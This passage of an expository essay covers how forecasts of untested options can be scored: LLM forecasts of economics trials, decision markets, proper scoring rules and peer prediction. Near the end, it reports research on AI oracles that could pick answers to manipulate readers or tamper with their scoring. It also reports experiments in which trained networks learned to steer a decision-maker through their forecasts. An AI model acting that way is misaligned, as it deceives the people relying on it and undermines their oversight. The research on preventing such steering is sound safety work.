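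The fifth requirement probably makes the models look better too, because it can exclude questions about trials that did not go to plan. Suppose researchers plan to test children after a year, but the schools close early and they test them after three months instead. The question no longer matches the result, so it is excluded. A government that adopts the program may face similar disruptions, so it should expect larger forecast errors than those measured on trials that went to plan. The reviewers who matched questions to results could not see the forecasts, however, so they could not select the accurate ones.

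### How close the forecasts came

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its developer says its training data ends. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model Vivalt tested, the cutoff was April 30, 2026, so Vivalt scored it only on papers released in May or later. That left 862 questions from 21 papers.

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. Its mean squared error, with each paper weighted equally, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Always predicting zero is a reasonable baseline because many economic interventions do very little.

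Part of Astra's error comes from chance in the trials themselves, because each trial measures an effect on a limited number of people and its result differs randomly from the true effect. Suppose a program's true effect is 0.10 and the trial has a standard error of 0.10. A forecast of exactly 0.10 will still typically miss the trial's result by about 0.10, which gives an expected squared error of 0.01. No forecaster could do better on average without knowing which people the trial would recruit and how it would assign them to groups.

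If the forecast f contains no information about that chance error, the expected squared gap between f and the trial's result splits into two parts:

E[(f − result)²] = (f − true effect)² + SE²

Vivalt subtracted the square of the trial's standard error (SE²) from each squared error. This was possible for 538 of the questions, which came from 19 papers.

| Forecast | All 862 questions | The 538, before correction | The 538, after correction |
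|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

The correction subtracts 0.0091 from every row, so Astra's lead stays the same in absolute terms. But its error is now 55% smaller than that of the other papers' average, compared with 43% before. In square-root terms, Astra typically missed the true effect by about 0.12 standard deviations, while the true effects were typically about 0.20. It could often distinguish a large effect from a small one, but its predictions were not precise.

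The correction also gives a rough check for leaked results. If a model had memorized a trial's result, its raw error would be zero and its corrected error would be −SE², but a true squared error can't be negative. A clearly negative average corrected error over many questions would suggest that the answers had leaked to the model, or that the standard errors were too large.

A decision-maker also needs to know how far to trust each forecast. Vivalt asked the models for a range that should contain the trial's result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, it did so 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of which forecasts to doubt.

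### Ranking effects without getting their size right

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had already tested an older model, GPT-4, on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how different people would answer after reading each version of the survey, then compared the simulated answers between versions, rather than asking it for the effects directly.

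GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. If GPT-4 had mainly been recalling published results, the correlation should have been lower for the unpublished studies.

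Predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still have large errors, though. A model that predicts twice the real effect every time has a correlation of 1, but its errors are as large as if it had always predicted no effect. Steve Bickley, of the QUT School of Economics and Finance in Australia, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. They could help a campaign choose between two messages but not decide whether either was worth the cost.

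The newer models in Vivalt's study exaggerated much less. When Astra's forecast for one question was 0.10 higher than for another, the reported effect was 0.086 higher on average.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Accuracy on one collection of experiments therefore doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another.

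### Could the models have seen the results?

Findings often become public before the paper is published. Vivalt's team of screening models found results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and an earlier program report. One author had described a finding to the press without mentioning the experiment. Vivalt excluded every paper with such a disclosure. The forecasting models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 included papers but some for the excluded papers, so this check detected at least some leaks.

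Comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same events can also help detect leakage. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) does this in an audit of forecasts about cancer trials, and Vivalt's data allow a simple version. The training data of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 ended in August 2025, eight months before Astra's, but its mean squared error on the same 21 papers was only slightly worse (0.0226 versus 0.0213). If many results had leaked during those eight months, Astra should have had a bigger advantage. The comparison can't detect leaks from before August 2025, because both models could have trained on them.

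Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to ten of the 21, as if all of them had leaked. On the remaining papers, every model still beat the average of the other papers. This test is strict because it also removes papers that a model forecast well without leakage. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Some plans gave the models findings from a pilot, a small trial run. These included the plans for two papers that supply 594 of the 862 questions, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and the other on racial discrimination by nursing homes. The nursing-home pilot had found racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes responded, which is a strong hint about what the full study would find. Using a pilot is legitimate, since a policymaker would use one too, but it makes the task easier than forecasting from a description alone.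 When Vivalt dropped every paper with pilot findings, only 251 questions remained. Astra's error rose slightly to 0.023 and the zero forecast's rose to 0.044, so Astra was still more accurate.

### How much depends on a few papers

Weighting each paper equally keeps the two large papers from dominating the mean squared error, but it also means that a question from any of the four papers that contributed only one counts as much as all 319 questions about Brazilian newspapers combined. Astra's error is 47% lower than the zero forecast's when each paper counts equally, and 36% lower when each question does. Astra's mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 whichever single paper is left out.

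The comparison with zero depends more on a few papers for the older models, which Vivalt could test on papers from January onward. Across all 36 papers, GPT-5.5's error was 62% lower than that of always predicting zero. Without the four papers released in January, it was 39% lower. GPT-5.5 was about as accurate either way, but those four papers accounted for more than two fifths of the zero forecast's total error. One of them studied a Khan Academy program in India and has "Massive Learning Gains" in its title. A forecaster who correctly predicts one or two huge effects can do much better than the zero forecast overall without doing much better on ordinary effects.

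Vivalt also tested a stronger baseline using an older collection of development studies. For each combination of intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt forecast each study's effect by averaging the effects in the others. After Vivalt rescaled the effects to the size of the 2026 ones, this method had a mean squared error of 0.035. Astra's error was much lower, at 0.021, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance, and the two methods forecast different trials.

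### Hiding the treatment

A model can beat these rivals without learning much about what treatments do. For example, it might have learned that opinions in a survey change more easily than incomes, and forecast a larger effect whenever the outcome is an opinion. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) checks for this by asking for each forecast twice, once with the full plan and once with the treatment hidden.

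The test used 878 comparisons between groups in 655 medical trials. Given the full trial plan, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a squared error 57% lower than that of a baseline that always predicts the average effect in earlier trials. When the treatment was hidden, its error was still 46% lower than the baseline's, so most of its apparent skill came from details such as the disease, the patients and the outcome. Revealing the treatment reduced the remaining error by 20% (interval 8% to 31%).

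That 20% is a minimum, because the rest of the plan often reveals the treatment. A language model could name the class of drug 45% of the time from the version with the treatment hidden, compared with 2% by chance. When Koyun swapped the treatment and comparison groups, Sonnet's forecast changed sign, as it should, in 86% of cases. A conventional machine-learning model trained on past trials beat the baseline by 21%, but it failed the test because hiding the treatment made its predictions more accurate.

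Leakage is harder to exclude here than in Vivalt's study. For 217 of the comparisons, the trial finished after the training cutoff of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. Revealing the treatment reduced the model's error on these comparisons by 1%, with an interval from −10% to 12%. That interval is too wide to determine whether the model's small gain on the full set came from memory.

Vivalt's rivals can't separate knowledge of treatments from knowledge of outcomes, but Koyun's method would work on economics trials too. Researchers could hide the intervention, keep everything else in the plan, and measure how much worse the forecasts get.

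### From programs with a trial to programs without one

A forecaster who has done well on several dozen trials may then make a forecast about a program that never had one. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), which returns to LaLonde's job-training question, shows what is needed to judge such a forecast by the forecaster's record. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues use machine learning and the tax records of nearly all American adults to predict what each trainee would have earned without the program, then subtract that prediction from what the trainee actually earned. Unlike Vivalt's models, this method needs people who have already been through the program, because it predicts only one of the two potential outcomes and must observe the other.

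They compared the results with 37 randomized trials of 24 programs. The effects on annual earnings ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93. The typical gap was $2,333, part of which was noise. Both estimates use the same trainees, so chance variation in the trainees' earnings cancels out, leaving the noise in the trial's control group ($1,366) and in the predictions ($795). The same correction as before gives the typical bias:

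√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

LaLonde's method had a typical bias of $4,485 on the same trials. Chetty and colleagues found that the improvement came from combining longer work histories with models flexible enough to use them. They don't claim to have removed hidden confounding, and a test clearly rejected the hypothesis that all 37 estimates were unbiased. But with the numbers of trainees usually available outside a trial, the total error, including noise, was $2,073, about the same as the $2,126 that chance alone produces in the trials.

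To evaluate a program without a trial, Chetty and colleagues assume that its bias comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials, which gives a margin of about $4,063 either way. Results from those trials show how this assumption could fail. When they left out two sets of evaluations, one of welfare-to-work programs and one of subsidized jobs, the estimated bias in the rest fell to zero. They take this as a sign that $1,717 is a cautious figure for ordinary training courses. But a researcher who had started with only those courses would have estimated no bias and been overconfident about welfare-to-work programs.

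The error can be much larger in other fields. Chetty and colleagues cite a study of Facebook advertising in which similar methods were badly biased, even with very large datasets, because the platform used information the researchers lacked to choose who saw each ad.

A trial's result may not apply to every version of a program. For Year Up United, a course for young adults, a trial in 2013–2014 found a gain of $9,627 a year. The tax-record method gave $10,116 for the same people, but $5,198 for those who enrolled in 2007 and $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. Applying the trial's figure to every year could therefore produce a larger error than using a slightly biased estimate for the right year.

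### Ideas nobody tests

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) uses a language model's output to help predict each participant's outcome, then subtracts the prediction before comparing the trial's groups. The prediction for a participant must not depend on which group that person is in, so on average the subtraction shifts both groups equally. The estimated effect therefore stays unbiased even if the predictions are useless, and good predictions reduce noise, in one case by as much as recruiting nearly 50% more participants would. This protection against bad predictions requires observed outcomes, so it doesn't extend to forecasts about actions nobody tries.

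Trials also test a selective sample of ideas, because someone has to think an idea is promising, find money for it and get permission to try it. Suppose a model predicts success for 90% of ideas that work and 10% of ideas that don't. Among 100 ideas that reached a trial, half of which work, it would predict success for 45 that work and 5 that don't, so 90% of its positive predictions would be right. Among 1,000 untested ideas, of which only 50 work, it would predict success for 45 that work and 95 that don't, so only 32% would be right. The model distinguishes ideas that work from ideas that don't equally well in both cases, but its record on trials would overstate how often its positive predictions about untested ideas are right.

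Selection can also cause a model's record to understate its accuracy on easy questions. Researchers seldom run a trial when everyone already agrees about the answer, so hard questions may be overrepresented in trials.

To apply the record to untested actions, researchers need an assumption much like unconfoundedness. Write f for the forecast, τ for the true effect and X for everything recorded about a proposal, including its kind and the forecast itself:

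E[(f − τ)² | X, had a trial] = E[(f − τ)² | X, had no trial]

Among proposals that look alike, whether a proposal gets a trial must be unrelated to the size of the forecast error. This condition fails if funders reject ideas because of weaknesses that don't appear in the written plan. There must also be overlap, meaning that proposals of every relevant kind had some chance of a trial. Overlap fails for anything so dangerous or expensive that nobody would test it.

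Researchers can test the assumption by holding out one kind of intervention at a time. They could measure a model's errors on every subject except education, set the width of its ranges from those errors, and check whether the ranges contain the results of education trials as often as they should. Repeating this for health, taxes and other subjects would show how much the errors vary by subject, though Vivalt's 21 papers are too few to divide in this way. There is reason to expect differences, because *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that earlier forecasts of economic field experiments had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

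It is hard to remove material about education from a language model's original training data, so a test like this checks the estimate of the model's error, not its ability to reason about something wholly new. Further training is easier to control. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on responses from past experiments and found that predictions improved even for studies they had held out completely. But a new study can still test a familiar kind of idea, so a test that holds out individual studies is easier to pass than one that holds out every study of a given kind.

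A funder could test the selection problem by running trials of some rejected proposals chosen at random. Suppose it tests all 50 proposals it likes and 10 of the 100 it rejects. Each of those 10 then counts ten times, as in the weighting of hospital records. If the mean squared error is 0.01 for the proposals it likes and 0.09 for the ones it rejects, the figure for all 150 is (50 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.09) / 150, or about 0.063. Using only the favoured proposals would understate the error by a factor of about six. The funder can include in the draw only proposals it would be willing to carry out.

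## Choosing between two developers: scoring forecasts when only one option is tried

A funder who tests some rejected proposals at random can measure a forecaster's errors fairly, as long as the forecaster isn't trying to influence which proposals are tested. But forecasters who are paid for accuracy have a reason to influence this, because nobody can prove them wrong about an option that is never tried.

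*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who has to hire one of two developers, A or B. The manager asks experts for each developer's chance of finishing a project on time, hires the one with the higher chance, and later scores only the forecasts about that developer.

The manager collects the forecasts through a decision market, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option. An expert earns money for making the forecast about the chosen option more accurate and loses money for making it less accurate. Changes to the other forecasts earn nothing.

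Suppose the market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. An expert who reports this honestly earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right. But if the expert also cuts B's figure to 65%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and pays the expert for improving A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

Experts can also gain by overstating an option's chances. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) repeats an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. A market puts two options' chances of success at 80% and 30%, but the correct figures are 80% and 75%. An expert who corrects the 30% to 75% earns nothing, because the decision-maker still picks the first option. An expert who raises it to 81% gets the second option chosen, and earns a reward because 81% is much closer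 to the truth than 30% was. The next expert earns nothing by restoring the 75%, so the false figure may stay.

### What a proper scoring rule does

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to score higher by misreporting their beliefs. It is strictly proper if they expect to score lower by misreporting. Paying every forecaster $5 whatever they report is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives them no reason to be honest.

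The squared error is strictly proper. Let f be the forecast and count the outcome as 1 if the developer finishes on time and 0 if not. The penalty is the square of the difference between the two. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90%.

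The second term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the forecast. It is 0.25 for an even chance and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain. Weather forecasters can't change it, but forecasters who influence a decision can lower it by steering the decision towards an option whose outcome is easier to predict.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show this with numbers that also fit a hiring decision. Suppose a manager asks one forecaster about two other developers, C and D, who have a 50% and a 25% chance of finishing on time. If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires C and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster lowers only C's forecast, to 20%, the manager hires D and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Every forecast the manager can check will look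 well judged, even though most projects will be late.

### Why no score is enough by itself

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can be strictly proper for all the options. Chen and colleagues extended the result to decision markets in which at least one option has no chance of being tried.

Suppose two forecasters both give C a 50% chance, but one believes D has a 25% chance and the other believes 10%. The manager hires C whichever report comes in, so D's outcome never affects the score, and both forecasters expect the same score from a given report. If a rule gave the first forecaster a higher expected score for saying 25% than for saying 10%, it would do the same for the second, who would then lie.

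### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues also found a remedy. The manager gives every developer some chance of getting the job, draws one at random, and divides the penalty for the forecast about that developer by the chance that developer had. A developer with chance d and expected penalty s adds d × s/d = s to the forecaster's expected total. The chances cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the manager had hired everyone, and can't gain by changing the chances. Researchers weight medical records in the same way.

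*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, students can't gain by neglecting the less likely ones.

Suppose the manager hires the developer whose forecast looks better 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time, so the score is multiplied by 20 when the other developer is hired. The table shows the forecaster's expected penalty for reporting honestly on C and D, and for reporting only 20% for C.

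| How the manager chooses and scores | Honest report | C run down to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the better-looking developer | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 5% chance for the other, ordinary score | 0.247 | 0.195 |
| 5% chance for the other, score divided by the chance | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Random hiring alone barely helps, because the manager rarely sees how C performs. With the weights, the lie lowers the expected score by 0.09, the square of the 30-point error. The weights also work in the market for A and B. Even though the manager favours B, the expert who honestly raises A's figure from 60% to 70% now expects to gain 0.01, and would lose 0.0225 by cutting B's figure to 65%.

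This honesty requires the manager to hire the worse developer one time in 20. That lowers the average chance of finishing on time by only 1.25 percentage points, but a hospital could not give 5% of its patients a treatment it expects to kill them.

The scores also become much noisier. A forecaster who honestly gives D a 25% chance usually receives a penalty of about 0.26. But about once in 80 projects, the manager hires D, D finishes on time, and the penalty is 11.25. If D's chance of getting the job were one in 1,000, that penalty would be over 560.

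In a market, the manager bears part of this risk, and Chen and colleagues prove that the possible loss grows without limit as an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero. A manager with a fixed budget must therefore give every option some minimum chance. If the manager could owe up to $100 before weighting and has $2,000 to spend, that minimum is 5%. With 20 options, the minimums add up to 100%, so the forecasts can no longer influence the choice. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that passes the risk to a third party.

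The manager must also accept the draw when it picks the worse developer. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior", since managers want faster developers. If forecasters expect the manager to draw again after an unwelcome result, they have the same reason to lie as before.

### Asking only for a recommendation

A manager who refuses to randomize can still get an honest answer to the narrower question of which option to take. The simplest way is to ask one expert and pay them a share of the profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows how much more the manager can learn without giving the expert a reason to recommend the wrong option.

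In their scheme, the expert recommends an option and then buys shares in the result at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project finishes on time, the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If the expert recommends C, each share is worth 50 cents on average, so the expert buys 50 and expects a profit of $12.25. If the expert recommends D, each share is worth 25 cents on average, so the expert buys 25 and expects a profit of $3. The expert therefore recommends C, and the number of shares bought shows C's chance of finishing on time.

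Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything except the best option and its expected value. If an option is worth $50,000 on average, the manager can't also pay the expert to reveal whether it is certain to yield $50,000 or has an even chance of yielding $100,000 or nothing. Any reward for such details would again give the expert a reason to favor predictable options. Under one common score, an honest forecast earns 1 if the outcome is certain but only 0.1 if ten outcomes are equally likely, so an expert would recommend a certain failure over a promising but uncertain project. The manager also shouldn't let experts bet against the project, since they would then profit from bad advice.

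Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by adding one assumption. Suppose the manager knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than $1,000. The manager can pay the expert the full value of the result plus a bonus of up to $1,000 for an accurate forecast. The bonus is too small to make a worse option worth recommending, so the expert picks the best one and describes its possible outcomes honestly.

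### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gets more information by making two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the other's. When they disagree about an option, the manager believes the more optimistic forecast and then picks the option that looks best.

Suppose both forecasters know that C has a 50% chance and D has 25%. Steering the manager towards the more predictable D no longer helps, because it lowers both penalties equally. Other lies fail too:

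- If one forecaster gives C only 20%, the manager believes the other's 50% and hires C, and the liar loses by 0.09.
- If one gives D 60%, the manager hires D, and the liar loses by about 0.12.
- If both give C 20%, the manager hires D and they tie, but either could have won by 0.09 by giving C 50%.

Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing their report alone, the manager picks the best option and gets an honest forecast about it, without randomizing. Forecasts about the rejected options can still be wrong, but the error is limited. If one forecaster is wrong enough about a rejected option, the other can win by making a forecast favorable enough that the manager tries it.

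The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose C's chance is 50% and D's is 40%, but one forecaster mistakenly believes that D's is 10%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the manager hires C and the two forecasters tie. If that forecaster gives D 51% instead, the manager hires D. The exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected score by about 0.01, but the rival's mistake worsens the rival's by 0.09, so the dishonest forecaster wins by about 0.08. Raising 30% to 81% in the decision market works the same way, except that it exploits the market's error instead of a rival's.

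Oesterheld objects that a simpler arrangement would work as well. The manager could pay one expert to recommend an option, with the pay depending on the result, and pay another under an ordinary proper scoring rule to predict that option's outcome. This works even if the two experts know different things.

Hudson replies that rewarding forecasters by results requires the decision-maker to put a value on outcomes, which is hard to do for everything people care about. Some outcomes could also change the decision-maker's values or ability to report them. Oesterheld answers that the decision-maker needs to rate only the outcome that happens. Hudson's method requires comparing whole sets of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which is harder. It may also reward forecasters for finding options that merely look good.

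Hudson thinks it is safer for people to choose when they can see all the possible consequences, but Oesterheld points out that decision scoring rules also allow this. Oesterheld grants that competition suits a wider range of preferences, such as those of someone who rejects any option with a 1% chance of disaster, whatever its average value. When people can judge the result of a decision afterwards, the arrangement with two separate jobs looks better because it doesn't depend on shared knowledge.

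### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts influence their own outcomes. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while any forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The expected squared error is lowest for a forecast of exactly 70%, at 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any higher forecast. The best-scoring forecast therefore leaves these patients without the extra care, and 90% of them die instead of 20%.

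Conditional forecasts avoid the contradiction, because "90% without the care, 20% with it" is correct whatever the hospital does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts work if they affect the outcome only by influencing which action is taken. They can fail if, for instance, a gloomy forecast discourages a developer who reads it.

But the hospital can then score only one of the two forecasts, so the manager's problem returns. A forecaster who reports honestly expects a penalty of 0.09 if the patient goes without the care and 0.16 if the patient gets it. It would do better by falsely claiming that the care raises the risk above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it.

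Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the penalty that tempts forecasters to steer. If n similar patients get the same treatment and a share m of them die, the hospital can score a forecast f with

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

This is the same correction for chance that Vivalt made to the errors in the economics forecasts, so an honest forecaster's expected penalty is zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses. The method still doesn't penalize lies about the other treatment, but a forecaster no longer gains by telling them. It needs at least two outcomes for every treatment the hospital uses, so it can't score a forecast about a decision made only once.

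Even an accurate forecast can do harm if people misuse it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients and reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones, so the policy favours patients who benefit less from the treatment.

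Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, but only 30% of the fast group would survive without it. The model correctly predicts that the slow group will live longer, so the centre stops treating the fast group, and their survival falls to 30%. If we compare a patient who survived with one who died, the model ranked them correctly 60% of the time before the change and 70% after it, counting ties as half. The model's score improved because the centre's use of it harmed patients.

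Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that if a model's predicted risks match what happens both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed any group's outcomes and is useless for decisions. But a model that warns of heart attacks may become less accurate because doctors prevent them. Accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show whether a model helps patients.

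Self-fulfilling forecasts can also hide progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If this rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may fall further, and doctors won't notice if the machines improve enough to save them.

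### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove a forecast's influence on its own score. They worry that an oracle, a powerful AI that only answers questions, could choose its answers for their effect on readers. In their design, a device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the AI automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. An AI that optimizes only for this reward does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

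The design requires a scoring system that the AI can't tamper with. It also requires that people not put a hidden question to a second AI, because the first AI would then have an incentive to predict a world in which people read the second AI's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the model the AI uses for planning.

Hiding the answer doesn't supply a missing outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an answer about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment on the hidden occasions. For C and D, the manager could hide the forecasts for 10% of projects and toss a coin to choose the developer for those. Each developer would have a 5% chance of a scored trial on any given project, and an ordinary proper scoring rule would be enough, because hidden forecasts can't affect the coin toss. For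 the other 90% of projects, the manager could hire the developer with the better forecast. The other developer would still get 5% of the projects, as in the scheme with weighted scores.

### Experiments with trained models

The proofs assume forecasters who maximize their expected score, which a trained neural network may not do. The experiments so far have been small. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, using only the occasions when its forecast was hidden. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

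The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were public. The design is meant to work this way, but an investor who reads the forecast wants to know what will happen after its publication. Here, publishing a forecast of 10.5 would have caused an outcome of 10.5. The experiment didn't test manipulation, because the network learned only from cases in which its forecasts had no effect.

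Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision market in which each learning agent had only some of the relevant information. Strictly proper scores for decisions let the agents learn to make good choices together.

Hudson tested whether networks learn to steer decisions and whether competition prevents this. In an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes, a network predicted the results of each action, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with good predicted results. Training accounted for how each forecast changed the decision-maker's choice, so the network could learn to influence that choice.

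Networks trained with an ordinary score learned this. They became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson trained networks to compete against copies of themselves, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. It worked best when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network so that the two copies made slightly different forecasts. This version reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. The random differences are only a mild test of the assumption that both forecasters know the same things, because neither copy had lasting knowledge that the other lacked, as a forecaster would if it knew its rival was wrong about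 D.

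## Pandemic policies and human extinction: scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's competing forecasters still need an outcome for the option the manager picks, and some questions never have one. Nobody will observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a national mask mandate, because the government never issued one. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to pay the forecasters who expected it. A sponsor can still reward forecasts on such questions by comparing them with one another, which economists call peer prediction. People who study the same question separately can't copy each other, so the truth is one of the few things that could make their answers match.

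### Two forecasters and no answer

Suppose Anna and Bob study separate evidence on whether the mandate would have saved at least 20,000 lives. Before they look, both think the chance is 50%. Each one's evidence indicates the correct answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A sponsor asks each for a yes or a no and pays both $10 if their answers match.

If Anna's evidence points to yes, the chance that Bob's does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. As long as Bob reports what he found, Anna expects to earn $6.80 by doing the same and $3.20 by lying, so she has a reason to be honest even though the sponsor never learns the answer.

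But Anna and Bob could also both say yes every time without looking at anything. They would always match and earn $10, more than they would earn by reporting their evidence, even though their answers would contain no information. If Anna alone went back to reporting her evidence, she would expect only $5.

Asking for probabilities adds another problem, because forecasters can earn more by reporting numbers they don't believe. Anna, whose evidence points to yes, now puts the probability at 80%. If her pay falls with the squared distance from Bob's number, she does best by reporting the number she expects from him, which is 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%. Bob can reason the same way and report 61% or 39%, so Anna should lower her report to about 54%. Each further round of this reasoning brings both reports closer to 50%, their belief before they saw any evidence. Waggoner and Chen showed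 in 2014 that payments for agreement draw out only what the forecasters know in common.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version for people with strong forecasting records. The organizer divides them into separate groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Because the forecasters know that the other group is skilled, they have reason to expect careful answers from it.

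Karger and colleagues use a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century to show what could go wrong when forecasters are scored against each other. Three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0, or all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who deviates loses the prize. If everybody knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and that modelling always leads to 500 million, the other two answers can no longer win. A wrong answer can still win if all the careful forecasters make the same mistake.

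Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other group won't find, such as an article in an obscure language. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each person has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. The drift towards 50% doesn't occur in the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, but only because its forecasters have no shared starting estimate.

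Their first study compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group entered a random draw for the same prize. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the third group's average. Lower numbers are better.

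| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring on outcomes for central forecasts. It did slightly worse for forecasts of the full range of possible values, and chance would not easily explain the difference. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts were predicting a group that was rewarded for accuracy. A panel can't be rewarded that way on a question whose outcome will never be observed.

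In the second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under existing conditions, and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Forecasters were instructed to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that nothing else changed at first. Without that instruction, a forecaster might reason that mandates are most likely when the epidemic is bad, and so predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

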